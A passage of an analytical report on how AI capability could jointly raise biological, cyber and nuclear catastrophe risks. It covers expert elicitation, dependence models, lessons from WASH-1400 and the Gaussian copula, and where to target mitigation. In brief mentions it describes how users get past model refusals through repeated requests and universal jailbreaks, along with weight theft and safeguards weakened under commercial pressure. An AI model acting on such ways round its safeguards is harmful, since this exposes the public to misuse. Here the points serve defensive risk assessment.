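| Source | Event | Comparison | With the stated AI capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths in 2028 | 0.3%, unconditional | 1.5% |
| Righetti | Epidemic started by a lone attacker, in one year | 0.15%, without the capability | 1.0% |
| Halstead and Righetti | Worm that does at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 | AI stops improving | About three times as likely |
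| Open Nuclear Network | Nuclear catastrophe with at least 10 million deaths before 2045 | 5%, unconditional | No estimate |
| None found | Two or more catastrophes in one year | No estimate | No estimate |

### One condition for all the risks

Even the biological and cyber estimates can't be combined as they stand, because one is conditional on an AI ability in virology and the other on an ability in software exploits. Neither study measures how closely those two conditions are linked, which we would need to know to model AI as a common cause. Biological and cyber risks would rise together if AI gained both abilities together, but if the abilities arrived independently, AI could raise both risks without making the catastrophes coincide more often than they would by chance.

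The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* comes closer, because the same people answered several questions under the same AI scenarios. The institute surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in May and June 2026. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant by 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

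The median expert gave a 1% chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 if AI progress is slow, and a 5% chance if it is rapid. Experts also expected the cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $46 billion in 2031 with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress. Going from slow to rapid progress therefore multiplied the estimated chance of catastrophe by five and the expected cybercrime losses by about 1.5.

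These scenarios describe what AI can do but include little about who can use it or how well safeguards work. The questions also don't match the three catastrophes. Cybercrime losses build up from many small frauds, and the question about mass deaths combines all the ways AI could cause a catastrophe. But the survey shows that a panel can answer several questions under the same condition, and a future round could include separate questions about biological, cyber and nuclear catastrophes.

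### Correlation between forecasters

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters estimated AI, biological and nuclear risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 9%. People who gave a high estimate for one risk also tended to give high estimates for the others.

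A correlation between forecasters' estimates of two risks is not evidence that the catastrophes themselves are correlated. Suppose a worried forecaster puts the biological risk at 1.5% a year and the cyber risk at 5%, while a calm one puts them at 0.3% and 1%. The estimates are perfectly correlated across the two forecasters, even though both think the catastrophes are independent.

These are the same figures as in the severe and ordinary AI conditions, so someone who can't tell which forecaster is right should again put the chance of both catastrophes at 0.039% instead of 0.027%. The increase comes only from the state-of-knowledge correlation described earlier and is not evidence that AI links the risks.

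The tournament's questions were also unconditional, so forecasters had to make their own assumptions about future policies. Williams lists this as a limitation in an article written with the institute about the biological results. Experts gave higher overall estimates of biological risk than superforecasters, but the two groups broadly agreed about specific routes, such as laboratory leaks and bioweapons. Some forecasters may not have reconciled their overall estimates with their estimates for specific routes, or they may have been thinking of routes that the questions left out.

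### Forecasts of AI have been too low

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that participants had underestimated AI progress. On four measures of it, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. For example, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI did so that July.

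The virology and exploit forecasts had the same problem, so the probability of the severe condition is the number an expert panel is most likely to set too low. Keeping it separate from the conditional risks makes the error easier to correct. In the running example, if new tests raised the probability of the severe condition from 50% to 80%, the biological risk would rise from 0.9% to 1.26%, and nobody would need to repeat the survey on epidemics.

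The review found almost no correlation between accuracy on the short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risk, so trusting whoever has forecast best so far would do little to solve this. It also found that the group's median was considerably more accurate than a typical member's forecast, which is a good reason to ask many people. But that result comes from questions with known answers, and it doesn't show that a median is accurate for catastrophes.

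### A protocol for asking

The following protocol combines methods from these studies with the probability limits described earlier. Nobody appears to have applied the whole protocol to the three catastrophes.

#### Define the condition by observable tests

"Very capable AI" means different things to different experts. A usable definition of the severe condition might be that, by a set date:

- a randomised trial finds that AI enables at least a quarter of novices to complete the main steps in making a virus
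- a second study finds that AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit within three months
- models with both abilities are free to download or have safeguards that ordinary users can get round.

The conditions must also cover every possibility without overlapping. If "severe" requires all three results, "ordinary" must include years when only one or two occur, or the analyst must add a third condition for them. The analyst should also specify how to classify a year if nobody runs the trials, perhaps by letting a named panel decide. The definition also needs a deadline, because a test that AI passes before the survey is finished can no longer distinguish between two possible futures.

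#### Ask each expert for both halves of the pair

Every expert should estimate the probability of each catastrophe in both the ordinary and the severe condition, as well as the probability of the severe condition itself. If one group estimated the ordinary condition and another the severe one, the gap between their estimates would mix the effect of AI with differences between the groups.

As with Ord's estimate for great-power war, the gap between the two answers may partly reflect other differences between the two worlds, such as more international rivalry. Experts should therefore say what else they expect to differ.

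The wording of questions about small probabilities also needs testing. In a public survey linked to the tournament, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million, according to a discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute announcement. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on experienced forecasters, but nobody had measured it. One precaution is to ask for the number of catastrophes in 100,000 such years and show familiar risks of a similar size beside the question.

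#### Ask about joint events directly

Separate estimates for each catastrophe can't reveal a cascade or any other link that remains once the AI condition is fixed. To estimate such a link, an analyst can ask, "If AI is in the severe condition and a biological catastrophe happens, what is the chance of a cyber catastrophe in the same year?" Multiplying the answer by the biological risk in the severe condition gives the chance of both in that condition.

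In the running example, an answer of 5% would mean that the severe condition explains the whole link. An answer of 20% would raise the chance of both catastrophes in a severe year from 0.075% to 0.3%. The expert should then explain the higher figure, because the reason might be a cascade that needs its own entry in the model.

#### Check the answers against the limits

Each expert's estimate of the overall risk of a catastrophe must be consistent with their estimates of its risk in the two conditions, and their joint estimates must stay within the Boole–Fréchet limits. In a severe year in the running example, these limits put the chance of at least one of the three catastrophes between 5% and 7.5%.

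Checks like these find real mistakes. In the study by Murray and colleagues, one expert seems to have overlooked the starting value and gave an estimate for attackers with AI that was only a third of that value. When answers conflict, the analyst should go back to the expert instead of adjusting the numbers, since only the expert knows which answer was wrong. Righetti did this with reviewers whose answers contained clear errors or inconsistencies.

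The number of questions has to stay manageable. Murray and colleagues needed 50 estimates from each expert for a single kind of attack, and only nine of the 43 experts they approached took part. They also had a language model play five different experts. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, so it is a doubtful substitute where the risk depends on unusually large numbers.

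#### Keep the spread between experts

Reporting only the median hides the most extreme estimates. Suppose five experts put a risk at 0.005%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 5%. The median is 0.3%, but the mean is about 1.3%, and more than three-quarters of it comes from the highest estimate. The choice of average matters less than whether the expert who gave that estimate is badly wrong or has noticed something the others missed, so the analyst should publish all five estimates with the reasons for them.

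Discussion can also narrow the spread of estimates for poor reasons. The forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected were much closer together in the second survey, after respondents had seen the trial results and one another's predictions. The trial results were new evidence, but some respondents may have just moved toward the group. Keeping everyone's first answers lets the analyst see how much the estimates changed.

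Murray and colleagues preserve the spread of expert estimates by simulating many possible outcomes, each using the estimates of one randomly chosen expert. If the analyst instead drew each number from a different expert, the worried forecaster's biological estimate could be combined with the calm one's cyber estimate, and the average chance of both catastrophes would fall from 0.039% to 0.027%. The simulation should also record which expert supplied each set of numbers, so that the analyst can report how often the catastrophes coincide according to each expert, and separate the links that experts believe in from those that appear only because some experts are more worried than others.

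## Testing how much the answer depends on the dependence assumption

After experts estimate the probability of each catastrophe, the analyst must still decide how the three depend on one another. That decision usually rests on the weakest evidence in the model. A reviewer can test how much it matters by changing the dependence while keeping the marginal probabilities fixed, then comparing the results.

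### Four structures with the same marginals

The running example already has three structures to compare: full independence, the shared condition (ordinary or severe) and the lethal shock. A fourth adds an extreme AI condition, such as a year when anyone can run systems far more capable than the existing safeguards can handle. The condition has a 1% chance of holding in any year, and when it holds, each catastrophe has a 50% chance of occurring (these figures are also invented).

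The extreme condition contributes 0.5 percentage points to each marginal probability (1% × 50%). To keep the marginals fixed, the analyst has to lower the risks in the other 99% of years to about 0.4% for biology, 2.5% for cyber and 0.25% for nuclear. If the catastrophes are independent within each condition, the chance of all three is:

1% × 50% × 50% × 50% = 0.125%

The other years add less than 0.0001%.

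| Result in one year | Independent | Shared condition | Lethal shock | Extreme condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of catastrophes | 0.0465 | 0.0465 | 0.0465 | 0.0465 |
| At least one | 4.59% | 4.58% | 4.45% | 4.01% |
| At least two | 0.056% | 0.074% | 0.12% | 0.52% |
| All three | 0.0002% | 0.0004% | 0.075% | 0.125% |

The extreme condition makes all three catastrophes about 600 times as likely to coincide as they would be if independent, and lowers the chance of at least one by about an eighth. Even if the extreme condition had only a 0.1% chance, it would make all three about 60 times as likely to coincide as they would be if independent.

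Rare extreme conditions therefore largely determine how often catastrophes coincide, and forecasts of typical conditions provide almost no information about them. A panel's median forecast of next year's AI, or even its 90% range, can leave out a condition with a 1% chance. Experience also helps little, because the extreme condition has an 82% chance of never occurring in 20 years, and those years would look safer than the marginal probabilities imply.

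The marginal probabilities limit how common such a condition can be. If the nuclear probability is 0.75%, a condition that gives nuclear catastrophe a 50% chance can't hold in more than 1.5% of years. An expert who thinks the condition has a 5% chance must also accept a nuclear probability of at least 2.5%. As with the lethal shock, whether modelling the condition raises or lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe depends on whether the experts' marginals already included it. If they left it out, adding it raises that chance to 5.4%.

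### Changing the inputs

The marginal probabilities are also uncertain, so the next test, shown in the table for the shared condition, changes the inputs and keeps the structure. "Severe-year risk" is the chance of a catastrophe in a given domain under the severe condition, so halving or doubling it changes the uplift from AI in that domain.

| Change | At least one | All three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.58% | 0.0004% |
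| Severe condition has a 10% or 90% chance | 2.35% or 6.80% | 0.00009% or 0.0007% |
| Severe-year biological risk halves or doubles | 4.22% or 5.28% | 0.0002% or 0.0008% |
| Severe-year cyber risk halves or doubles | 3.36% or 7.01% | 0.0002% or 0.0008% |
| Severe-year nuclear risk halves or doubles | 4.34% or 5.04% | 0.0002% or 0.0008% |
| All three severe-year risks halve or double | 2.75% or 8.12% | 0.00005% or 0.003% |

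The last row matters because of the state-of-knowledge correlation described earlier, which makes errors in the three estimates likely to go together.

The inputs affect the chance of at least one catastrophe much more than the structure does. These input changes move that chance by a factor of about 3.5, mostly because of the cyber risk and the probability of the severe condition. The structure has more effect on the chance of all three, moving it by a factor of 600, compared with about 55 for the inputs. The chance of all three is equally sensitive to all three severe-year risks because the model multiplies them. However likely the severe condition is, the shared-condition model never makes all three catastrophes more than about 2.8 times as likely as independence would.

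The reviewer should also test the case where capable AI helps cyber defenders more than attackers. If this cuts the cyber risk in the severe condition from 5% to 0.5%, the chance of at least one catastrophe falls to 2.4%, a bigger change than any of the four structures produced. To isolate the effect on dependence, the reviewer can keep the overall cyber risk at 3% but swap the figures for the two conditions, giving 5% in the ordinary condition and 1% in the severe one. All three catastrophes are then about half as likely to occur together as they would be under independence.

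### The 1978 review of WASH-1400

WASH-1400, a study the NRC published in 1975, used fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance that a reactor core would melt. A review panel appointed by the NRC (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*) supported the general method but was scathing about parts of the study's treatment of dependence.

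Their main example was the control rods that shut a reactor down. WASH-1400 estimated the chance that three neighbouring rods would all fail to go in, given that a single rod failed about once in 10,000 attempts. If the rods failed independently, all three would fail once in a trillion attempts. If 1% of single failures affected every rod, all three would fail once in a million attempts. WASH-1400 treated these as lower and upper bounds and took their geometric mean (the square root of their product), which is one in a billion.

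An ordinary average of the same two bounds gives about one in 2 million, 500 times as high. Lewis and colleagues saw no reason to prefer the geometric mean, and wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". An analyst could make the same mistake with the running example by averaging the independent figure for all three catastrophes and the upper limit of 0.75%. The geometric mean is about 0.012% and the ordinary average is about 0.38%, but neither uses any information about AI.

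Some better evidence about reactor shutdowns came from Germany, where operators testing an American-designed reactor had found the whole shutdown system inoperable. NRC staff used that one failure in 659 reactor-years to estimate a failure probability four to five times as high as the one in WASH-1400. Lewis and colleagues recommended giving bounds instead of a single number when data are too scarce even for this kind of estimate, and varying the method of calculation to see how far the bounds move. They added that bounds must be narrow enough to be useful. The 0 to 0.75% range for all three catastrophes probably isn't.

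The panel also objected that WASH-1400 considered common causes only for accident sequences that ordinary analysis had already found fairly likely. This excluded apparently negligible sequences that a fire or an earthquake could make likely. In the running example, someone might drop the combination of a biological and a nuclear catastrophe because its probability is only 0.007% if the two are independent, even though it is 25% in the extreme condition.

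A probability calculated without considering the mechanism of failure can mislead, as happened in an analysis of the Browns Ferry fire. Four relief valves kept working for about five and a half hours and then failed. The WASH-1400 analysts treated the time of failure as random and calculated a 63% chance that the valves would have failed sooner. But all four drew on the same air supply, which ran out after heavy use. Lewis and colleagues compared the analysts' reasoning to arguing that a car which went 250 miles on one tank of petrol has a 15% chance of going 500 on the next.

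The Lewis Committee could not tell whether WASH-1400's overall probability of a core melt was too high or too low, because some of its errors raised the estimate and others lowered it. WASH-1400 probably understated common-cause failures, but it also gave operators little credit for improvising, which is what saved the reactor at Browns Ferry. The committee was sure only that the error bands were too narrow. The *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which drew on earlier reviews for the Electric Power Research Institute, argued that the results were more likely pessimistic and that, if they were optimistic, it was by a factor of less than four.

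After the review, the NRC withdrew any endorsement of WASH-1400's executive summary. According to the NRC's short history, *Reactor Safety Study*, the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island then made the study relevant again. The accident began with a minor fault and grew worse through a small leak and operators' mistakes. WASH-1400 had identified all of these as important sources of risk, so its ranking of dangers proved more useful than its absolute probabilities.

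### The Gaussian copula

Before 2008, banks pooled mortgages or bonds and sold claims on the pool in layers called tranches. Investors in the lowest tranche took the first losses. The senior tranche typically covered about 80% of the pool, so its investors lost nothing until losses exceeded about 20% of the pool. Their safety depended on how likely many borrowers were to default together, much as the chance of all three catastrophes depends on how strongly they are linked.

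A copula is a formula that combines marginal probabilities into a joint one. David Li proposed using copulas to value these securities in a 2000 paper, and the Gaussian version became the industry standard. In its simplest form, each company's value depends partly on a market factor shared by all companies and partly on a factor of its own, and the company defaults if its value falls too low. A single correlation sets the weight of the market factor, which has the same role as the AI condition.

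Donnelly and Embrechts (2010), in *The Devil is in the Tails*, explain that the Gaussian copula has no tail dependence, so the more extreme two events are, the closer the formula comes to treating them as independent. They compared it with another formula, the Gumbel copula, using 5,000 simulated pairs of values from each. Both sets had the same marginals and a correlation of about 0.7, so checking only those would not have distinguished the two models. However, both values were more than two standard deviations above average in 43 of the Gaussian pairs and 70 of the Gumbel pairs, and more than three standard deviations above average in one Gaussian pair and five Gumbel pairs.

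*Extracting information from structured credit markets*, a Bank of England paper, also criticises the Gaussian copula model it sets out to replace for giving too little weight to the chance of many firms defaulting together. The three main rating agencies had adopted the Gaussian copula by the end of 2004. Donnelly and Embrechts believe that many companies would have avoided the top-rated senior tranches if they had tested the prices with other copulas.

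However, they reject the popular claim that the formula caused the crisis. Banks that sold on their loans had less reason to check whether borrowers could repay, and many people believed that house prices could only rise. Firms did far too little testing of what would happen if prices fell across the country, the extreme condition that mattered, and they could not have learned from a better copula how likely such a fall was.

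The model's poor fit to market prices was also a visible warning. In the model, correlation was a property of the pool, so every tranche should have implied the same figure. In practice, traders had to use a different correlation for each tranche to match market prices, and sometimes no correlation matched.

Many of the model's users knew about these problems. *'A device for being able to book P&L'* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2013) describes five modellers who gave their opinion of it before the crisis, and four were critical. Banks kept it because it gave them a common language. A trader whose model differed too much from the accountants' could also lose the right to record a trade's expected profit on the first day, and bonuses depended on that. For similar reasons, agencies could keep using an estimate of AI dependence despite its flaws if several of them had built their plans around it.

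### Attackers and institutions adapt

Some critics would object that all of these tests keep the conditional probabilities fixed, even though people respond to events. Suppose a new safeguard halves the severe-year biological risk, which lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe from 4.58% to 4.22%. If some of the blocked attackers turn to cyberattacks instead and raise the severe-year cyber risk from 5% to 5.5%, the chance goes back up to 4.47%, which removes about 70% of the benefit. AI systems may adapt too. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that calculations based on an average time between failures are inadequate for a system that can find new ways to fail.

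Adaptation can also reduce risk, as the operators at Browns Ferry showed. A model that leaves out any restrictions imposed on AI after a first catastrophe may overstate how often catastrophes coincide.

The usual reply is that the analyst can rerun the model whenever conditions change. This is a good reason to keep the inputs separate and record when each was last checked. Rerunning the model works best for observable changes, such as the release of a more capable AI system or the failure of a safeguard.

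But a rerun comes after attackers have adapted, and with rare catastrophes the first clear sign that they have changed their methods may be a successful attack. Experts also need time to revise their estimates, and AI can overtake a survey's conditions before they finish, as it did with the virology test. Updating the numbers may not be enough if the model's structure is wrong. Donnelly and Embrechts make this point about copulas, which are static. They argue that letting the parameters change over time doesn't help much in extreme markets, when the model matters most.

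People may also respond to the model. MacKenzie and Spears describe how using a financial model can change the market until the model no longer fits it. If a government moved staff from cyber defence to biosecurity because a model showed a low cyber risk, attackers could exploit the change. To predict this, an analyst would have to model what attackers know and want, which the conditional formula leaves out.

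### Signs of a bad model

A reviewer can find some errors with arithmetic alone, and others by asking where a number came from. Apart from double counting, these are the main warning signs:

- **The results break the probability limits.** In the running example, the chance of all three catastrophes can't exceed 0.75%, the smallest marginal, and the chance of at least one can't be below 3%, the largest.
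- **The expected number of catastrophes changes with the dependence.** If it moves from 0.0465 when the analyst changes only the structure, the marginals have changed by mistake.
- **A dependence parameter has no stated mechanism.** The analyst should be able to say what the catastrophes share and how it could fail. The mechanism can also be too narrow. The NRC's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* describes plant owners who tried to prove that redundant machines had different small parts, when the real cause was often a failing in how the plant was run.
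- **One parameter needs several values.** If the analyst has to change a supposedly fixed correlation to get a sensible answer to each question, the structure is probably wrong.
- **The model has no extreme condition.** It may still give a reasonable chance of at least one catastrophe, but its figure for all three deserves little trust.
- **The chance of all three is a single precise number.** The analyst should show how it changes under at least two structures with the same marginals.
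- **Nobody outside the team can trace a result back to its inputs.** WASH-1400 was nearly a foot thick, and Lewis and colleagues found its calculations so hard to follow that outside experts struggled to review them.

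## Deciding where mitigation should go

A government that wants to lower the three risks could try to keep AI out of the severe condition or strengthen the defences in each domain. Reactor operators also choose between many possible improvements, and their analysts use importance measures to show how much each part of a plant affects its overall risk. These measures are easy to calculate for the AI condition, but they don't include the cost of a remedy.

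### Three measures of importance

Importance measures compare the current risk with the risk if some event were impossible or certain. In the running example, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.0465 a year, but it would be 0.018 if the severe condition never occurred and 0.075 if it always did. The NRC's glossary of PRA terms defines five measures, three of which are especially useful here.

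Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of the risk that would disappear if the event never happened:

(0.0465 − 0.018) ÷ 0.0465 ≈ 61%

Risk achievement worth is the number of times greater the risk would be if the event were certain:

0.075 ÷ 0.0465 ≈ 1.61

Birnbaum importance is the gap between the two extremes:

0.075 − 0.018 = 0.057

That gap is 5.7 percentage points in the yearly sum of the three risks, which is 4.65%. (The 61% and the 1.61 look alike only because the severe condition has a 50% chance.)

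In *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983) recommend using a measure of how far the risk could fall to choose improvements, and risk achievement worth to decide which existing protections most need to stay reliable. The extreme condition from the sensitivity tests, which has a 1% chance of occurring in any year, shows how far the two measures can differ.

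| Importance measure | Severe condition (50% chance) | Extreme condition (1% chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Fussell-Vesely | 61% | 32% |
| Risk achievement worth | 1.61 | 32 |
| Birnbaum | 5.7 points | 147 points |

The last figure is above 100 because an extreme year has 1.5 catastrophes on average. A government that ranked the conditions by Fussell-Vesely importance would work on the severe condition, but if it used risk achievement worth, it would focus on whatever now keeps the extreme condition rare. If the chance of the extreme condition rose from 1% to 2%, the yearly sum would rise by about 1.5 points, while the same increase for the severe condition would add less than 0.06.

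Birnbaum importance doesn't depend on the event's own probability. Haugen and Rausand, in *Importance of Basic Events*, note that this may be a weakness, since an event can score highly even if it almost never happens. For AI, this independence is partly an advantage, because the probability of the severe condition is the input forecasters are most likely to get wrong. If that probability were 10% instead of 50%, the Fussell-Vesely figure would fall from 61% to 24% and risk achievement worth would rise from 1.61 to 3.2, but the Birnbaum figure would still be 5.7 points. Haugen and Rausand also suggest calculating Birnbaum importance from rough estimates, then looking for better data on the events that score highest.

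### Why importance is not cost-effectiveness

The 61% is the benefit of a policy that makes the severe condition impossible, and no such policy exists. To compare real policies, an analyst needs to know how far each would move the probability and what it would cost:

Benefit per dollar = Birnbaum importance × reduction in probability ÷ cost

Suppose $1 billion could either lower the chance of the severe condition from 50% to 49% or cut the biological risk by a tenth in both conditions. (These effects are invented.) The first option would take 0.057 points off the yearly sum and the second would take off 0.09, even though the severe condition has a Fussell-Vesely importance of 61%, compared with 19% for biological catastrophes. To match the second option, the money spent on AI would have to lower the chance of the severe condition by about 1.6 points.

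Nuclear regulators have received similar advice. In *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), a letter to the NRC's chairman, the agency's advisory committee on reactor safeguards thought it best to calculate how each option would change the plant's overall risk, and to use importance measures where this was difficult. It also called the choice of measure somewhat arbitrary. Some plants rated a component as highly significant if its Fussell-Vesely importance was above 0.5% and its risk achievement worth was above 2, while others used different cut-offs, and nobody knew how these choices related to the frequency of accidents.

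The committee also warned that analysts usually calculate importance for one item at a time, and a group can matter a great deal even if none of its members does. AI developers may be such a group. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, tested leading models for *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) and found that their safeguards varied greatly between companies and between domains. An attacker refused by one model could therefore look for another that will help. Strengthening one company's safeguards may achieve little while a similarly capable model with weaker safeguards is available, even if strengthening every company's safeguards would achieve a lot.

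### Comparing measures in the running example

The next table compares an upstream measure, which halves the chance of the severe condition, with downstream measures that halve the risk in one domain under both conditions.

| Measure | Sum of the three risks | Reduction in points | At least two in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.65% | – | 0.074% |
| Halve the chance of the severe condition | 3.23% | 1.43 | 0.042% |
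| Halve the biological risk | 4.20% | 0.45 | 0.051% |
| Halve the cyber risk | 3.15% | 1.50 | 0.041% |
| Halve the nuclear risk | 4.28% | 0.38 | 0.056% |
| Halve the severe condition and the biological risk | 2.93% | 1.73 | 0.029% |

The upstream measure, halving the chance of the severe condition, reduces risk about three times as much as halving the biological risk, but slightly less than halving the cyber risk. About 70% of its benefit comes from preventing cyber catastrophes, so the benefit depends heavily on how AI affects cyber risk. If capable AI helped defenders enough to lower the severe-year cyber risk from 5% to 0.5%, the upstream measure would reduce risk by only 0.3 percentage points, less than halving the biological risk would.

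The sum also weights all catastrophes equally. Suppose a biological or nuclear catastrophe does five times as much harm as a cyber one. Halving the cyber risk would then prevent 1.5 units of harm per century, the least of any single measure, while halving the chance of the severe condition would prevent the most, at 3.1 units. The ranking of measures can therefore change with how bad each catastrophe is, even if the links between them stay the same.

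The last row shows how benefits can be counted twice. The upstream measure alone reduces risk by 1.43 percentage points and the biological measure alone by 0.45. Together they reduce it by 1.73 points, which is 0.15 less than the sum of their separate reductions. The upstream measure lowers the biological risk from 0.9% to 0.6%, so halving the remaining risk removes only 0.3 points. The 0.15-point difference represents catastrophes that either measure alone would have prevented. If two agencies each reported the benefit of their own programme, both would count these catastrophes.

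Measures can also have a greater combined benefit than the sum of their separate benefits when one makes another possible. Chan and colleagues regard control over access as the most consequential safeguard on biological AI models because it determines whether developers can enforce later safeguards. For example, monitoring users achieves little if anyone can download the model and run it privately. An analyst should therefore estimate the effect of a whole package of measures rather than add up their individual effects.

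### The case for acting upstream

The strongest argument for upstream measures is that one measure can lower all three risks and may also cover routes to catastrophe that nobody has thought of. Developers can restrict who uses their most capable models, protect the weights from theft, train models to refuse dangerous requests and monitor how customers use them. They could also slow down. If the severe condition would otherwise begin next year, delaying it by a year would prevent 0.057 catastrophes on average. Any benefit after that depends on what people do with the extra time, and a delay could also hold back AI that helps defenders.

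Weight security can be valuable even though theft is only one route to the severe condition. In the earlier example of an uneven shock, there is a 1% chance each year that thieves steal and publish a model's weights. Halving that chance would cut the yearly sum by about 0.36 points, nearly as much as halving the nuclear risk. But Harvard's Belfer Center says that the United States has no comprehensive federal rules on how developers must protect their weights, and that companies' own safety frameworks are vulnerable to competitive pressure.

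The evidence on developers' safeguards is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the major developers have trained their general-purpose models to refuse harmful requests, but that protections on specialised biological and chemical tools tend to lag behind. Many safeguards have not been thoroughly tested. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) that how well a safeguard works may depend on the model and how its developer releases it.

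Developers' own figures can be hard to turn into a reduction in risk. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) reports that Meta claimed a 98% refusal rate on bioweapons requests for its Muse Spark model. The share of attackers who fail may be lower than 98%, because a person can ask again. If each request had an independent 2% chance of success, someone who tried 35 times would have about an even chance of getting an answer. Real attempts aren't independent, since a good jailbreak might work every time while a clumsy request might never work. A failure to refuse also matters only if the model's answer is useful.

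### The case for acting downstream

Even if upstream measures removed the severe condition completely, the yearly sum would still be 1.8%. Downstream measures can lower that remainder, and they work against attackers who don't use AI. They also become more important once a dangerous model's weights are public.

#### DNA synthesis screening

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that ordering synthetic DNA is probably the simplest way to make a modified pathogen, so a supplier that checks its orders can stop an attacker whichever AI model they used. The main weakness is that an attacker can go to a lax supplier. The Belfer Center points out that American screening rules apply to federally funded research and don't bind every private supplier.

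AI-designed sequences may get past this screening, so *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends using AI to predict what a sequence would do. In the running example, screening that halved the biological risk in ordinary years but did nothing in severe ones would lower the risk by 0.075 points, a sixth of the 0.45 in the table. Downstream measures should therefore be judged by how well they work in the severe condition.

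The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected safeguards on AI models and screening to remove most of the biological risk that AI adds, but they forecast the combined effect, which doesn't show how much each measure contributes. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) also favoured defences in both AI and biology. They were confident that these could reduce risk now, but found it hard to set a baseline for measuring the improvement.

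#### Patching

Cyber is the largest of the three risks in the running example, so better patching could have a large effect. Attackers can exploit a known flaw until organisations install the patch, so helping slow organisations update may do more good than finding more flaws. Patching quickly is also risky, as the failed restarts at the NSA showed, so organisations need a way to test a patch and undo it if something breaks.

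#### Human control of nuclear decisions

A rule that a human must authorise any launch protects against false warnings, whether they come from AI, a cyberattack or a faulty satellite. But that person needs time and a separate source of information. If an officer sees only an AI system's summary of the data, the human and the AI amount to little more than one check. There are no published forecasts of how much such a rule reduces the risk of nuclear war, so it is hard to rank against the other measures.

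#### Response capacity

Hospitals, stockpiles and backup networks can keep an emergency below the threshold for a catastrophe, or reduce the harm from one that crosses it. The expected number of catastrophes captures only the first benefit. Sienicki and Sienicki give a formula that helps with the second when the concern is permanent ruin:

Chance of permanent ruin through catastrophe = chance of catastrophe × (1 − chance of avoiding permanent ruin if it happens)

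Halving either factor has the same effect on the result, and the formula doesn't require independence. It leaves out ruin that occurs without a catastrophe, such as a gradual and permanent loss of human control, which hospitals and stockpiles would not help prevent.

Early detection is particularly weak in biology. The Belfer Center finds that health systems often notice an outbreak only after it has begun to spread. Chan and colleagues list AI-enabled pathogen surveillance among proposed priorities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says AI's help with detection, vaccines and drugs is likely to be a key part of the response, given the limits of current safeguards.

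### When the safeguard becomes the common cause

An upstream safeguard protects several domains, so its failure can expose them all at once. Suppose one barrier, such as a company's system for detecting misuse, covers all three domains and fails 2% of the time. The alternative is a separate barrier for each domain, each of which fails independently 10% of the time.

| Result | One shared barrier | Three separate barriers |
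|---|---|---|
| All three domains open | 2% | 0.1% |
| At least two open | 2% | 2.8% |
| At least one open | 2% | 27% |
| Average number open | 0.06 | 0.3 |

The separate barriers make it 20 times less likely that all three domains are open together, but they do worse on every other measure, and on average they leave five times as many domains open. If each open domain does one unit of harm, the shared barrier is better unless having all three open does about 13 extra units, for instance because the combination overwhelms every emergency service. The comparison also depends on the shared barrier being five times as reliable as each separate one. A company might achieve this by putting its best staff and most of its money into one system.

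It is usually better to have both a shared barrier and a separate one for each domain. If an attacker must get past both, and they fail independently, each domain is open 0.2% of the time and all three are open at once 0.002% of the time.

In practice, an AI model's separate safeguards for biology and cyber may fail together, because a single jailbreak may defeat both. FAR.AI's tests for *AI Security Leaderboard* measured the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets round a model's refusals across a wide range of requests. Some strong jailbreaks worked in more than one domain.

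Organisational pressures can also weaken several seemingly different safeguards at once. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* compares seven techniques for making AI systems safe against seven general conditions in which they might fail. It tentatively concludes that the techniques share many of these conditions, though with notable variation. One is developers' unwillingness to accept a "safety tax", the money or performance they give up to make a system safe. A company losing customers, for example, might weaken its refusals, monitoring and testing at the same time. The paper also suggests keeping alternative techniques in reserve in case the usual ones stop working.

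### Diversity and separation

Nuclear engineers have two standard remedies for this problem. Diversity means doing the same job in different ways, for example with one electric pump and one steam-driven pump. Separation means keeping redundant equipment in different rooms, with different cables and power supplies, so that a single fire can't reach all of it. At Browns Ferry, better separation of the cables would have protected more of the cooling systems from the fire.

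Both remedies act on the coupling. A defence against the root cause would instead have made the fire less likely, by banning candles or using foam that doesn't burn. The shared barrier shows how differently the two approaches work:

- A defence against the root cause that halves the barrier's failure rate, from 2% to 1%, also halves the chance that all three domains are open and the average number open.
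- A defence against coupling might replace it with three independent barriers that each fail 2% of the time. The chance that all three domains are open falls from 2% to 0.0008%, but the average number open stays at 0.06, and the chance that at least one is open rises from 2% to 5.9%.

A government that mainly wants to avoid simultaneous biological, cyber and nuclear catastrophes should fund independent barriers. These barriers won't reduce the expected number of catastrophes unless they are also more reliable than the alternatives.

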